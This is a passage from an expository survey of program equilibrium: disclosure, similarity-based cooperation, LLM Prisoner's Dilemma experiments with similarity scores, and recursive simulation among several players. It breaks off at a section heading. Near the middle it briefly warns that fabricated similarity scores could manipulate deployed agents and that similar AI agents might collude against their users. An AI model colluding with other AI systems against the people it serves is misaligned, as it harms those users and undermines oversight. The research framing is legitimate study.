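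Column could offer $7, which either type would accept, and keep $3. Or Column could offer $1. A weak Row would accept, leaving Column $9, while a strong Row would fight, leaving Column with an expected loss of $1. The low offer averages $4 for Column, so Column makes it. Half the time the two sides fight and waste a total of $4, although both would have preferred to settle if Column had known how strong Row was.

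Row could prove its strength by revealing its battle plans. But suppose Column could then use the plans to cut Row's chance of winning to 60 percent. Row would then expect only $4 from a fight, so Column would offer no more than that. A strong Row therefore keeps its plans secret and fights.

Conditional disclosure removes this risk. Column's program offers $8 to an opponent that proves it is strong, and $1 otherwise. Row's program reads Column's program and reveals the plans only if doing so will get a strong Row the $8 offer. A strong Row now gets $8 instead of $7, a weak Row still gets $1, and Column averages $5.50 instead of $4. The two sides never fight, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

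DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games of this kind, giving conditions under which the players can reach outcomes that are efficient given everyone's private information. They also build on the ε-grounded FairBot to show how programs that simulate each other can implement conditional disclosure.

The programs must be able to verify what the others reveal. In the dispute, a weak Row would claim to be strong to collect $8, but it has no plans it could show as proof. Source code might provide such proof if a program's goals are written there in readable form, though a neural network's goals are much harder to read. Disclosure may also reveal more than the players need to know. Oesterheld expects that players usually won't see an opponent's full source code, which he thinks may be for the best because a developer may not want to release all its secrets. A player might instead receive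 much less information, such as a measure of how similar the two programs are.

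## Cooperation from a measure of similarity, 2022–2026

### One number in place of source code

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, reduce each program's knowledge of its opponent to a single number that measures how differently the two programs make the current decision. The players still submit programs, here called policies. Each policy receives the number but not the opponent's code, then chooses an action or a probability for each action. The number may be noisy, and the two policies may receive different values.

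Oesterheld and colleagues see three problems with full source code. It is rarely available in practice. It allows so many equilibria that the players may struggle to settle on one. It is also poorly suited to machine learning, because at least one of two neural networks would have to take as input a network as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. In the only published attempt they knew of to apply machine learning here, Adrian Hutter fixed the structure of the programs and left only a few parameters to learn.

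In their "diff meta game", a function called diff takes the two submitted policies, π₁ and π₂, and returns a reading for each, d₁ and d₂. Player i receives the expected value of

uᵢ(π₁(d₁), π₂(d₂)).

An equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the policies, as in a program game.

A single real number could still carry the opponent's entire source code, encoded in its digits. The main results therefore cover only numbers that behave like a difference, and policies that use them in a simple way. A threshold policy (σ, θ, σ′) plays the strategy σ if the number it observes is at most θ, and σ′ otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the useful threshold policies cooperate up to θ and defect above it, so θ is the amount of difference they tolerate. The copy-checking program is a policy of this kind, with θ = 1/2 and a number that is 0 for identical texts and 1 for all others.

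### Why neither player becomes less tolerant

The paper's main example uses the same payoffs as here: 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each player submits only a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂. Each policy's reading is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent for each player. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap between them is 0, no reading exceeds 1, and both policies always cooperate.

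Suppose Column keeps a threshold of 1 and Row tries others.

| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When Row lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9, both readings rise by 0.1, because the policies now differ by that much. Column cooperates 10 percentage points less often. Row cooperates 20 points less often, because its readings are higher and its tolerance is lower. Row gains 0.2 from its own reduced cooperation and loses 0.3 from Column's, a net loss of 0.1. A higher threshold doesn't help Row either, because it also makes the policies differ. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

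Row's cooperation falls twice as fast as Column's, so the equilibrium requires the opponent's cooperation to be worth at least twice what a player gains by defecting. Here it is worth three times that gain. With Howard's payoffs it is worth exactly twice the gain, so Row neither gains nor loses by deviating.

Cooperation also declines gradually when the players' policies differ. Players with thresholds of 1 and 0.9 still receive payoffs of 2.5 and 2.9, whereas two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves receive 1 each if their code differs by a single space.

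Any threshold θ above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both players submit it, and each then gets 1 + 2θ. If both submit 0.5, for instance, both cooperate half the time and get 2. Mutual defection, with both thresholds at 0 or below, is also an equilibrium.

In this example, the amount of noise doesn't affect how much the players can cooperate. If the noise becomes ten times as large, the players can choose thresholds ten times as large, and the game is the same as before. This assumes that the players can make their policies as different as they like, which real programs may not allow. The shape of the noise does matter, because if the noise has no upper limit, no pair of thresholds gives full cooperation in equilibrium. With Howard's payoffs and normally distributed noise, the players cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium and get at most 1.5 each.

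### A folk theorem with one bit

How much cooperation does the loss of source code rule out? In one sense, none. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the following folk theorem:

**For any strategies in the base game, some diff function makes them the outcome of an equilibrium if and only if they give each player at least their minimax value.**

As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the players randomize independently. The result holds even if diff is noiseless, gives both policies the same value, and returns only 0 or 1.

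The proof adapts the copy-checking construction by moving the check from the programs to the diff function. Each player submits a policy that plays the agreed strategy if the function returns 0 and holds the opponent to the minimax value if it returns 1. The function returns 0 for this pair of policies and 1 for any other, so neither player gains by deviating, as in Tennenholtz's proof. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax value, because a player can guarantee that much with a policy that ignores the function's output.

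But the theorem's diff function is tailored to each outcome and need not measure difference. In the lopsided agreement from the first section, Row always cooperates, Column cooperates half the time, and they get 1.5 and 3.5. To support this outcome, diff has to return 0 for Row's policy against Column's, although they play differently. It also has to return 1 for Column's policy against a copy of itself, because otherwise Row could submit that copy and get 2.

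With full source code, a single game supports every outcome in the folk theorem, because a program can recognize one particular text and punish all others. A policy that receives only a sensible measure of difference has to treat all equally similar opponents alike, including its own copies. This removes most of the unequal equilibria. The equilibria of the base game, including mutual defection, survive under any diff function, because a policy can ignore the number.

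### When the best equilibrium is fair

The uniqueness theorem makes this precise for threshold policies. It has two conditions on the game:

- The game is symmetric, so that swapping the players changes nothing.
- Payoffs are additive, meaning that each player's payoff is a part that depends on their own action plus a part that depends on the other's. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here qualifies, because defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating always adds 3 to the other's.

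There are three more conditions on diff:

- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does.
- Swapping the policies, or swapping who receives which reading, doesn't change the probabilities of the readings.
- Large differences are uninformative. Whatever a player wants to do, they can find a policy that does it, or very nearly does it, while looking as different from the opponent's policy as possible.

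Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. So if a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists, its payoffs are unique and at least as good for both players as those of any other equilibrium. The proof shows that equilibrium policies treat similar opponents at least as well as dissimilar ones, so a player who gets less than the opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

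The theorem narrows the problem of choosing an equilibrium but does not remove it. In the threshold example, players still have to agree on θ, but they both prefer 1 to any lower value.

Oesterheld and colleagues use counterexamples to show that the conditions are needed. In one, if both players cooperate, they also play Chicken for an extra payoff, which makes payoffs non-additive. A measure of similarity can get them to cooperate but doesn't determine who swerves. In another, one player occasionally gets a reading that indicates a large difference even against an exact copy. If this happens 10 percent of the time, that player defects 10 percent of the time and averages 3.1, while the opponent, whose readings are accurate, averages 2.7. The player with worse information does better, so a player might want to keep its own readings unreliable.

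### Training networks to use the number

A player can work out a good threshold by hand, but a network in a complicated setting has to learn both what cooperation is and when to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues built a game to test this. Each action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function stands for cooperation and another for defection, but a player may also choose a function between the two or far from both. Players lose points for straying from the defecting function, and lose five times as many when the opponent strays from the cooperative one. Each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Because the game lasts one round, reputation and retaliation can't produce cooperation.

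Each policy was a small network with about 9,000 parameters. It received the ten numbers and a reading, which was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise between 0 and 0.1.

The networks took turns learning a better reply to each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. This is a bootstrapping problem. The policy of cooperating only with similar opponents is worthwhile if the opponent already follows it. Against any other opponent, the best reply is to defect, and random networks almost never follow the cooperative policy at the start.

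The remedy was a short round of pretraining called "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". Each network trained separately for 100 steps to score well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks. All 28 network pairs pretrained this way learned to cooperate at low readings and to defect more at higher ones. The networks then trained against each other as before.

| | Runs | Runs ending in partial cooperation | Average payoff |
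|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 26 | 0 | −5.26 |
| Pretraining | 28 | 26 | −2.77 |

With pretraining, the average payoff is a little over halfway from that of mutual defection to that of mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from the uniqueness theorem. To check whether the networks had reached an equilibrium, the researchers tried 10,000 small random changes to each one. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved a network's payoff.

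These results show that networks can learn such equilibria with help, but the results depend heavily on that help. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. In the weakest of the 26 successes, a player scored −4.85, barely better than mutual defection. Pretraining also uses random networks as the opponents to defect against, and a trained defector may look much more similar to the network it faces than a random network does.

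The researchers also tried LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its opponent will learn. They tested 128 combinations of settings, then ran the best two 20 more times each. Partial cooperation emerged in 12 runs with one combination and 13 with the other, but payoffs were only slightly above those of mutual defection. The same settings could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point.

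### Giving language models a similarity score

Language models can understand a similarity score without this training, because the score can be described to them in words. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They asked each model to maximize its own points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to its own. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each step.

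The wording of the prompt took several attempts. When it said only that the model was X percent similar to its opponent, some models interpreted this as similarity in style or values, and others as the chance that the two answers would match. The final version defines similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It adds that each agent is still trying to maximize its own points and that the other agent sees the same information.

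When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the models fell into four groups:

| Models | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, reached between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then back to none |
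| GPT-5.4 mini | No cooperation at any score |
| GPT-4o | Random choices throughout, with slowly rising cooperation |

GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that defection is better whatever the other player does, and that an identical reasoner would conclude the same, so both would defect. The models that cooperated mostly wrote about maximizing their own payoff and rarely about the players' combined welfare. Their superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers.

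Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference, but raising only the benefit of cooperation led Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma to cooperate almost always once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 percent. Some changes that logically shouldn't have mattered also affected the results. For example, Gemma defected when the prompt described the agents as 30 percent different instead of 70 percent similar, and under that wording it cooperated only at a difference of 0.

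Four more games gave mixed results. In a three-player public goods game, Gemini still cooperated at high rates at 60 percent similarity and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 percent cooperation and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the similarity score mattered mainly when it was low enough to reduce cooperation.

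### Scores that mean nothing

In the same study's controls, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The models may therefore not have been responding to the score itself.

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. The sources were seven published tests, on subjects from moral dilemmas to career interests, and three tests the researchers made themselves. One of these three measured play in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. The other two compared random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so a high score was luck. The source barely changed how much the models cooperated, although the prompt urged them to think hard about its relevance. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized the random scores as noise, but when a random score reached 100 percent, DeepSeek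 still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

The researchers also computed real similarity scores for these five models and had the models play using those scores. For one set, they counted how often two models gave the same answers on a test. For another, each model judged the similarity by reading the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers. The average payoffs were as follows, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for mutual cooperation.

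| Test | Score from matching answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row is the most worrying. The models answered the academic questions so differently that they almost always defected when they saw the measured similarity score. When they judged for themselves, they found each other similar and mostly cooperated, perhaps only because explanations written by different models sound alike.

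Kundu and colleagues caution that later models may examine the basis of a similarity score more critically. Meulemans and colleagues let models infer similarity from records of earlier play instead of giving them a score. The records give a model more to check, but also let it predict its opponent without relying on similarity.

### The b-similarity equilibrium

Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. Suppose all players use the strategy s, and one of them considers switching to s′. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes the others will keep playing s. Here the player assumes that each of the others will also switch to s′ with probability b, and otherwise keep playing s. With two players, s is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

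u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s).

With b = 0, this is the ordinary condition for a symmetric Nash equilibrium. With b = 1, s has to be the best strategy for everyone to use at once.

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the calculation is short:

- If both players defect, each gets 1. A player who considers cooperating expects the opponent to cooperate too with probability b, for an average of 3b. This is more than 1 if b is greater than 1/3.
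- If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who considers defecting expects 1 with probability b and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3b. This is more than 3 if b is less than 1/3.

Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/3, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the players are indifferent. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2 with Howard's payoffs, and 1/5 or 1/10 when the payoff for mutual cooperation is 5 or 10. This fits the models' behavior fairly well. Six of them switched from defection to cooperation near the middle of the scale, and they switched earlier when the payoff for cooperation was higher. Gemini switched sharply at about 50 percent when it had more room to reason.

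A game may have no b-similarity equilibrium when b is strictly between 0 and 1. In the study's version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they tie, each gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets $2 more than the lower price and the other gets $2 less. If both charge $2, a seller who considers switching to $5 expects 5b dollars, which is more than $2 if b is above 2/5. If both charge the same higher price, a seller expects to gain by going $1 lower if b is below 1/2. So when b is between 2/5 and 1/2, a seller expects to gain by changing price whatever price they share, and randomizing over prices doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

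### Who supplies the number, and can it be faked?

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants the players to cooperate could supply the similarity reading, or that agents might notice that they come from the same code base. In either case, the reading has to depend on the policies that the players actually submit. Otherwise it is only a tag that any player can carry. Biologists have simulated populations in which individuals cooperate with others who carry the same tag, and cooperation can persist for a while as new tags appear. But in a single game between two players, a defector can carry any tag, so every equilibrium results in mutual defection.

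Cooperation is still possible when players can sometimes fake similarity. In one variant of the threshold example, each player tries to make the opponent's reading 0 and succeeds with probability f. Failed attempts go unnoticed. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both still get 3. A player who switches to DefectBot gets the opponent's cooperation only when the fake succeeds, and so averages 1 + 3f. With these payoffs, cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium as long as f is at most 2/3. The ε-grounded FairBot had the same limit on ε, because a successful fake also makes a program cooperate regardless of what its opponent does.

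The scores in the language-model study mostly fail this test. A developer could train a model to answer a personality questionnaire like everyone else but defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model would still score high. Suppose four models cooperate whenever they see a high score, and GPT-5.4 mini always defects. Each model plays all five, including a copy of itself. With Howard's payoffs, the cooperators average 1.6 and GPT-5.4 mini averages 2.6, so a developer who cared only about points would imitate GPT-5.4 mini. A score based on how models play the Prisoner's Dilemma would be harder to exploit, provided the model can't tell the test from the real game.

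Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores. Similar agents might also use accurate scores to collude against their users.

### Designers or superrational players?

The two papers justify cooperation differently. In the threshold example, a player who submits a less tolerant policy changes the similarity measurement the opponent receives, and so changes what the opponent does. Cooperation is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium between designers.

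In a b-similarity equilibrium, the player's choice is evidence about what a similar opponent is choosing, but it doesn't affect the opponent. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory may act on this evidence, while a causal decision theorist will defect at any b. Kundu and colleagues therefore present the concept as a description of how models reason and don't claim that ideal agents should reason this way. They also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models leaned further toward evidential decision theory, so this kind of reasoning may become more common.

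Even an evidential decision theorist needs the right value of b, the probability that the opponent would switch if the player did. This is different from how often the two agree, since two DefectBots always agree but neither would ever switch. When GPT-5.4 mini plays its own copy, its prediction that an identical reasoner will also defect is correct and consistent with a score of 100 percent.

In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that people find such questions hard because they seldom face a very similar opponent, and can't easily tell whether even a sibling counts as one. Copies of a program, however, are common, and they also allow a causal argument for the same threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model that can't tell whom it is playing, and a share b of its opponents are copies of it. If the other opponents all defect, making the model cooperate gives it 3b on average,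 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. The developer should then choose cooperation if b is above 1/3. This argument doesn't rely on superrationality, because changing the model also changes its copies.

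## Simulation among three or more players, 2024–2025

Most of the programs described so far face a single opponent. Oesterheld's ε-grounded programs from 2018, which act immediately with a small probability and otherwise run the opponent and react to its move, stop working when a third player joins. In work presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Cooper and colleagues repaired them. If all the programs receive the same random numbers, the repaired versions can support nearly every outcome that copy-checking programs can. If each program has only its own random numbers, programs that rely on simulation alone cannot support some of those outcomes.

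### Two opponents to run

With three players, the obvious program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. As when a two-player program also runs itself, each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, so for small ε simulations multiply faster than they stop. Let h be the probability that the program ever finishes. Either it stops at once, or both of the programs it runs have to finish, so

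h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, the applicable solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the program finishes only about 5 percent of the time.

In some games, a program needs to run only one of the others, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own, and each defector takes 2 for itself instead. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs a randomly chosen other player and copies its move. If one player switches to DefectBot, each of the others will defect about 90 percent of the time, because it ran either DefectBot or the other player, which had run DefectBot. The defector then averages about 2.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The same holds if the probability of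 cooperating outright is any positive value up to 1/3.

This works because the programs don't need to know who defected first. Defecting in response hurts all the other players, including the one who started it.

### When the punishers need a culprit

Cooper and colleagues also construct a game in which it matters which player defected. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the payoffs unchanged, or transfer 3 from Player 2 to Player 3 or from Player 3 to Player 2. Player 1's choice never affects its own payoff.

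| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects, nobody reacts | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 2 defects, player 1 fines player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects, player 3 defects in return | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 2 defects, players 1 and 3 both punish | 0 | 5 | 11 |

If only one of the others punishes player 2, it still gets 8, more than the 6 it gets by cooperating, so both must punish it to bring its payoff below 6. But player 3 punishes player 2 by defecting, so player 1 sees two defectors and has to fine player 2, who started it. Fining player 3 instead would give player 2 another 3.

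Running one randomly chosen player fails here. Suppose player 1 runs players 2 and 3 equally often and fines whichever one it sees defect, while players 2 and 3 copy each other. For simplicity, take ε to be almost 0. If player 2 always defects, so does player 3. Player 1 then fines player 2 half the time and player 3 the other half, the two fines cancel out, and player 2 averages 8. Player 1 could run player 2 more often, but it would then run player 3 less often, making defection safer for player 3, so no choice of probabilities deters both.

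### One list of random numbers

The repair depends on how programs get their randomness. Cooper and colleagues give each program an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, instead of having it draw them while it runs, as is usual. Anyone who runs the program can then choose which list it receives. In the version with shared randomness, all the players' programs start with the same list.

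The list determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. If T numbers come before the first one below ε, the program is in round T + 1. It simulates every earlier round, then acts on what happened in them:

```
correlated ε-grounded πBot, in a game with n players:
    T = how many numbers on the list come before
        the first one below ε
    for each round t from 1 to T:
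        run all n programs, using the list without
        its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record their actions as round t
    play the action π chooses for the recorded rounds
```

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.03, 0.47. The fourth number is the first one below 0.05, so the real programs are in round 4.

| Round | List the programs receive | Earlier rounds they simulate |
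|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03, 0.47, … | none |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.03, 0.47, … | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.03, 0.47, … | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.03, 0.47, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

Every simulated program receives a shorter list than the program that runs it, so it is in an earlier round. All chains of simulations end at the number 0.03, however many programs each one runs. A simulated program can't detect that its list has been shortened, so it can't determine whether its round is the real one. Players in a repeated game that might end after any round face the same uncertainty.

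The program runs itself along with the others, so its record includes its own past moves. It can therefore use strategies that the 2018 programs could not, such as grim trigger, which always defects after a defection, and win-stay, lose-shift.

The number of runs still grows very quickly if the programs repeat their work. In a three-player game, a program in round 20, the average round when ε is 0.05, would start about 275 billion runs. Only 57 of these are different, because three programs act in each of the 19 earlier rounds. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, a technique called memoization, the expected running time is finite. Without memoization, the programs still halt with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite.

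Filan finds it sad that the scheme seems to need so much coordination, since the world has many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld agrees that this is a drawback the original programs didn't have. If the players choose different values of ε, the simulations still end at the first number below all of them, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game. If the players use different public lists, the programs also halt, but they lose the benefit of sharing one.

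### Flagging private randomness

A program may also have a private list of random numbers, and the other programs can't predict an action that depends on it. In Oesterheld's example, a thief picks one of 20 resources at random, and the only defense is to wait at the right one.

In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, a simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action if the simulated program reads its private list. The other programs can then treat the symbol as a deviation and punish it. The scheme checks whether the program reads the list because no general method can determine whether its action depends on what it reads. The symbol also keeps private numbers out of the recorded history, so all the programs still record the same history after one of them has randomized.

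In some games the harshest punishment is unpredictable, so punishing can require private randomness. The programs therefore look for the first player who deviated and ignore what the punishers do afterwards.

Filan objects that a player might feel entitled to its private randomness for legitimate uses such as choosing a password, since anyone could work out a password chosen with public numbers. Oesterheld answers that the scheme could punish anyone who used the password to break in, but he accepts that a better version might permit private randomness where it does no harm.

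### The folk theorem with shared randomness

If all but one of the programs are correlated πBots with the same ε, every player's expected payoff equals their average payoff per round in the corresponding repeated game. This gives Cooper and colleagues their main positive result:

**With shared randomness, any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than their minimax value are the outcome of a program equilibrium of correlated ε-grounded πBots, if ε is small enough.**

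In the game with fines, all three programs cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated so far. After a defection, player 1 fines whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect. If player 2 starts defecting in some round, it gets 11 if that round is the real one, which has probability ε, and 5 if the real round comes later. Its expected payoff is 5 + 6ε, or 5.3 when ε is 0.05, compared with 6 for cooperating. Player 3 faces the same choice, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/6.

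Unlike Tennenholtz's folk theorem, this one requires every player to get strictly more than the minimax value, but it also covers outcomes that depend on a common source of randomness. For example, the two friends who want to alternate between restaurants meet only about half the time when each program's chain has its own length. With a shared list, both programs are always in the same round, so the friends always meet.

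Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they also allow equilibria that are barely better than being punished by everyone. He sees one advantage in the shared list because it makes the reachable payoffs form a continuous range, which may help players find a compromise.

### One simulation for everybody

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) reached a similar result by using a single device to run the simulation. Before the players act, the device simulates all of them playing the game and shows them the outcome.

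A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players who see a result know that they are real and defect whatever the simulated players did. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small probability, such as 1 percent, that no further simulation runs and the players have to act immediately. Players at higher levels see the results from all the levels below them before acting.

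With a 1 percent chance of refusal, the game is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 0.99. In both games, round k has a weight of 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.01 in a player's average payoff. This weight is the round's share of the total in the repeated game, and the probability that round k is the real one in the game with the device. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over, with any number of players. Its unfair equilibria also carry over, such as one in which a player has to accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect these equilibria to matter less in practice, since people would have to agree to use the device and would do so only if they expected to gain.

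The equivalence also holds from the point of view of a player inside the game. A player about to act has seen how many simulations ran below it, and it faces that exact situation only once. Thirders and one school of halfers therefore agree on the probability that the player is being simulated, though they disagree in other games. If the device refuses 1 percent of the time, the player should be 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation.

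All of this assumes that a simulated player can't tell that it is simulated. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a nonprofit if the other does, and they authorize a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. They send her programs that take the amounts chosen in the nested simulations and return an amount to donate. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her computer and donates what the top-level programs choose. Unless her computer has a security flaw, the programs can't distinguish the real run from a simulated one. If the programs had to make the payments themselves through online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

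Limiting the number of nested simulations causes another problem. If the device never runs more than three, players who see three simulations know that they are real and defect. Players who see two can then no longer influence anyone by cooperating, so they defect too, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels as it does in a repeated game of known length.

Cooper and colleagues describe their programs, very roughly, as a decentralized version of this device, in which the shared list determines how deep the simulations go. DiGiovanni and Clifton also used a shared device to coordinate stopping in their 2023 work on disclosing secrets. The programs in that work had access to each other's exact probabilities, whereas a πBot gets only one sampled action from each run.

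### Separate lists, separate histories

If shared random numbers are not available, Cooper and colleagues have each program use its own list and pass shortened copies of it to every program it simulates. They call this program the uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot. It halts as reliably as the correlated version, but the players' programs simulate different histories. One program may simulate a long history in which it and its partner have been punishing Alice, while the partner's program simulates one in which everyone cooperates. Only the first program will then punish Alice in the real game.

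How much this matters depends on the game. In an example with three pirates and 30 pieces of gold, each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If several defect, the two with the lowest numbers get 14 each. Two lawyers can enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

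With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate in equilibrium. If any pirate deviates, the other two both hire lawyers. A pirate who starts defecting gets 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise, so the expected payoff is at most 10 if ε is no more than 1/5.

With separate lists, pirate 1 can defect with probability q without being easily caught. Its program bases the decision on the number just after the first one below ε. Shortening the list doesn't remove that number, so in any one program's simulated history, pirate 1 either defects in every round or never defects. Each of the other two pirates therefore detects the deviation with probability at most q, independently of whether the other detects it and of whether pirate 1 really defects.

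The others can respond to a defection by hiring lawyers or by defecting themselves. If ε is close to 0, pirate 1's average payoffs are as follows:

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | If the others hire lawyers | If the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100% | 9 | 14 |

Lawyers don't deter rare defections because punishment requires two of them. If pirate 1 defects 10 percent of the time, both others notice only 1 percent of the time. Defecting in return deters rare defections, because one punisher is enough to leave a cooperating pirate with nothing. But it can't deter frequent ones, since a defecting pirate 1 still gets 14 when the others defect in return. If pirate 1 defects 75 percent of the time, he gets more than 10 against either response. Mixing the two responses doesn't help, so uncorrelated πBots can't sustain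 full cooperation here.

For very small q, the chance that two programs punish together is about q², which is negligible. Such a deviation is unprofitable only if the losses that each punisher can impose *alone* add up to at least the deviator's gain.

### Punishments that add up

That condition is easy to meet when payoffs are additive, meaning each player's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff. Two punishments then do the same total damage whether or not they happen at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that in this case, uncorrelated πBots can reach any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and exceed every player's minimax value.

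The game with fines is additive. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q. Players 1 and 3 each detect the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each then takes 3 from player 2. Player 2 loses at least 6q(1 − ε), which is more than it gains if ε is below 1/6. All three players can cooperate in equilibrium without a shared list.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is also additive, so the theorem covers the lopsided agreement in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. The 2018 programs can't support this agreement. They react only to Column's last move, so Row's program can't punish a forbidden defection without also punishing the agreed ones. A program that tracks the round number can support it. For example, Column can cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and defect in even-numbered ones, while Row's program punishes only defections in odd-numbered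 rounds. Cooper and colleagues make the same point with a trust game.

### Programs that only run other programs

A cleverer simulation does help in another of their trust games, where payoffs aren't additive. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives twice the amount and then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. If player 2 returns $4, player 1 ends up with $4 and player 2 with $2.

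Uncorrelated πBots can't sustain this outcome. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 detects this with probability q and withholds the money, player 2 averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars.

At q = 0.25 this is $2.25, more than the $2 player 2 gets by being fair. But player 1 could run player 2's program twice, on separate random lists, and send the money only if the program is fair both times. Player 2's average then becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2, so player 2 submits a program that is always fair. That program never simulates anyone, so player 1 can run it any number of times without starting an endless chain.

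To find the limits of this approach, Cooper and colleagues define a broad class of "simulationist" programs. A program is simulationist if it uses the players' programs only by running them, and every opponent it gives them is either one of the players' programs or itself simulationist. The definition is recursive and starts from programs that run nothing, such as DefectBot.

Without the condition on opponents, a program could get information about another's text indirectly. For example, Row's program could run Column's program against a third program that cooperates only if Column's text contains a certain word. If Column's program is an ε-grounded FairBot, it will usually copy the third program's action. Row's program could then detect whether the word is there without reading Column's text, which would make copy-checking possible again.

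### Why simulation falls short

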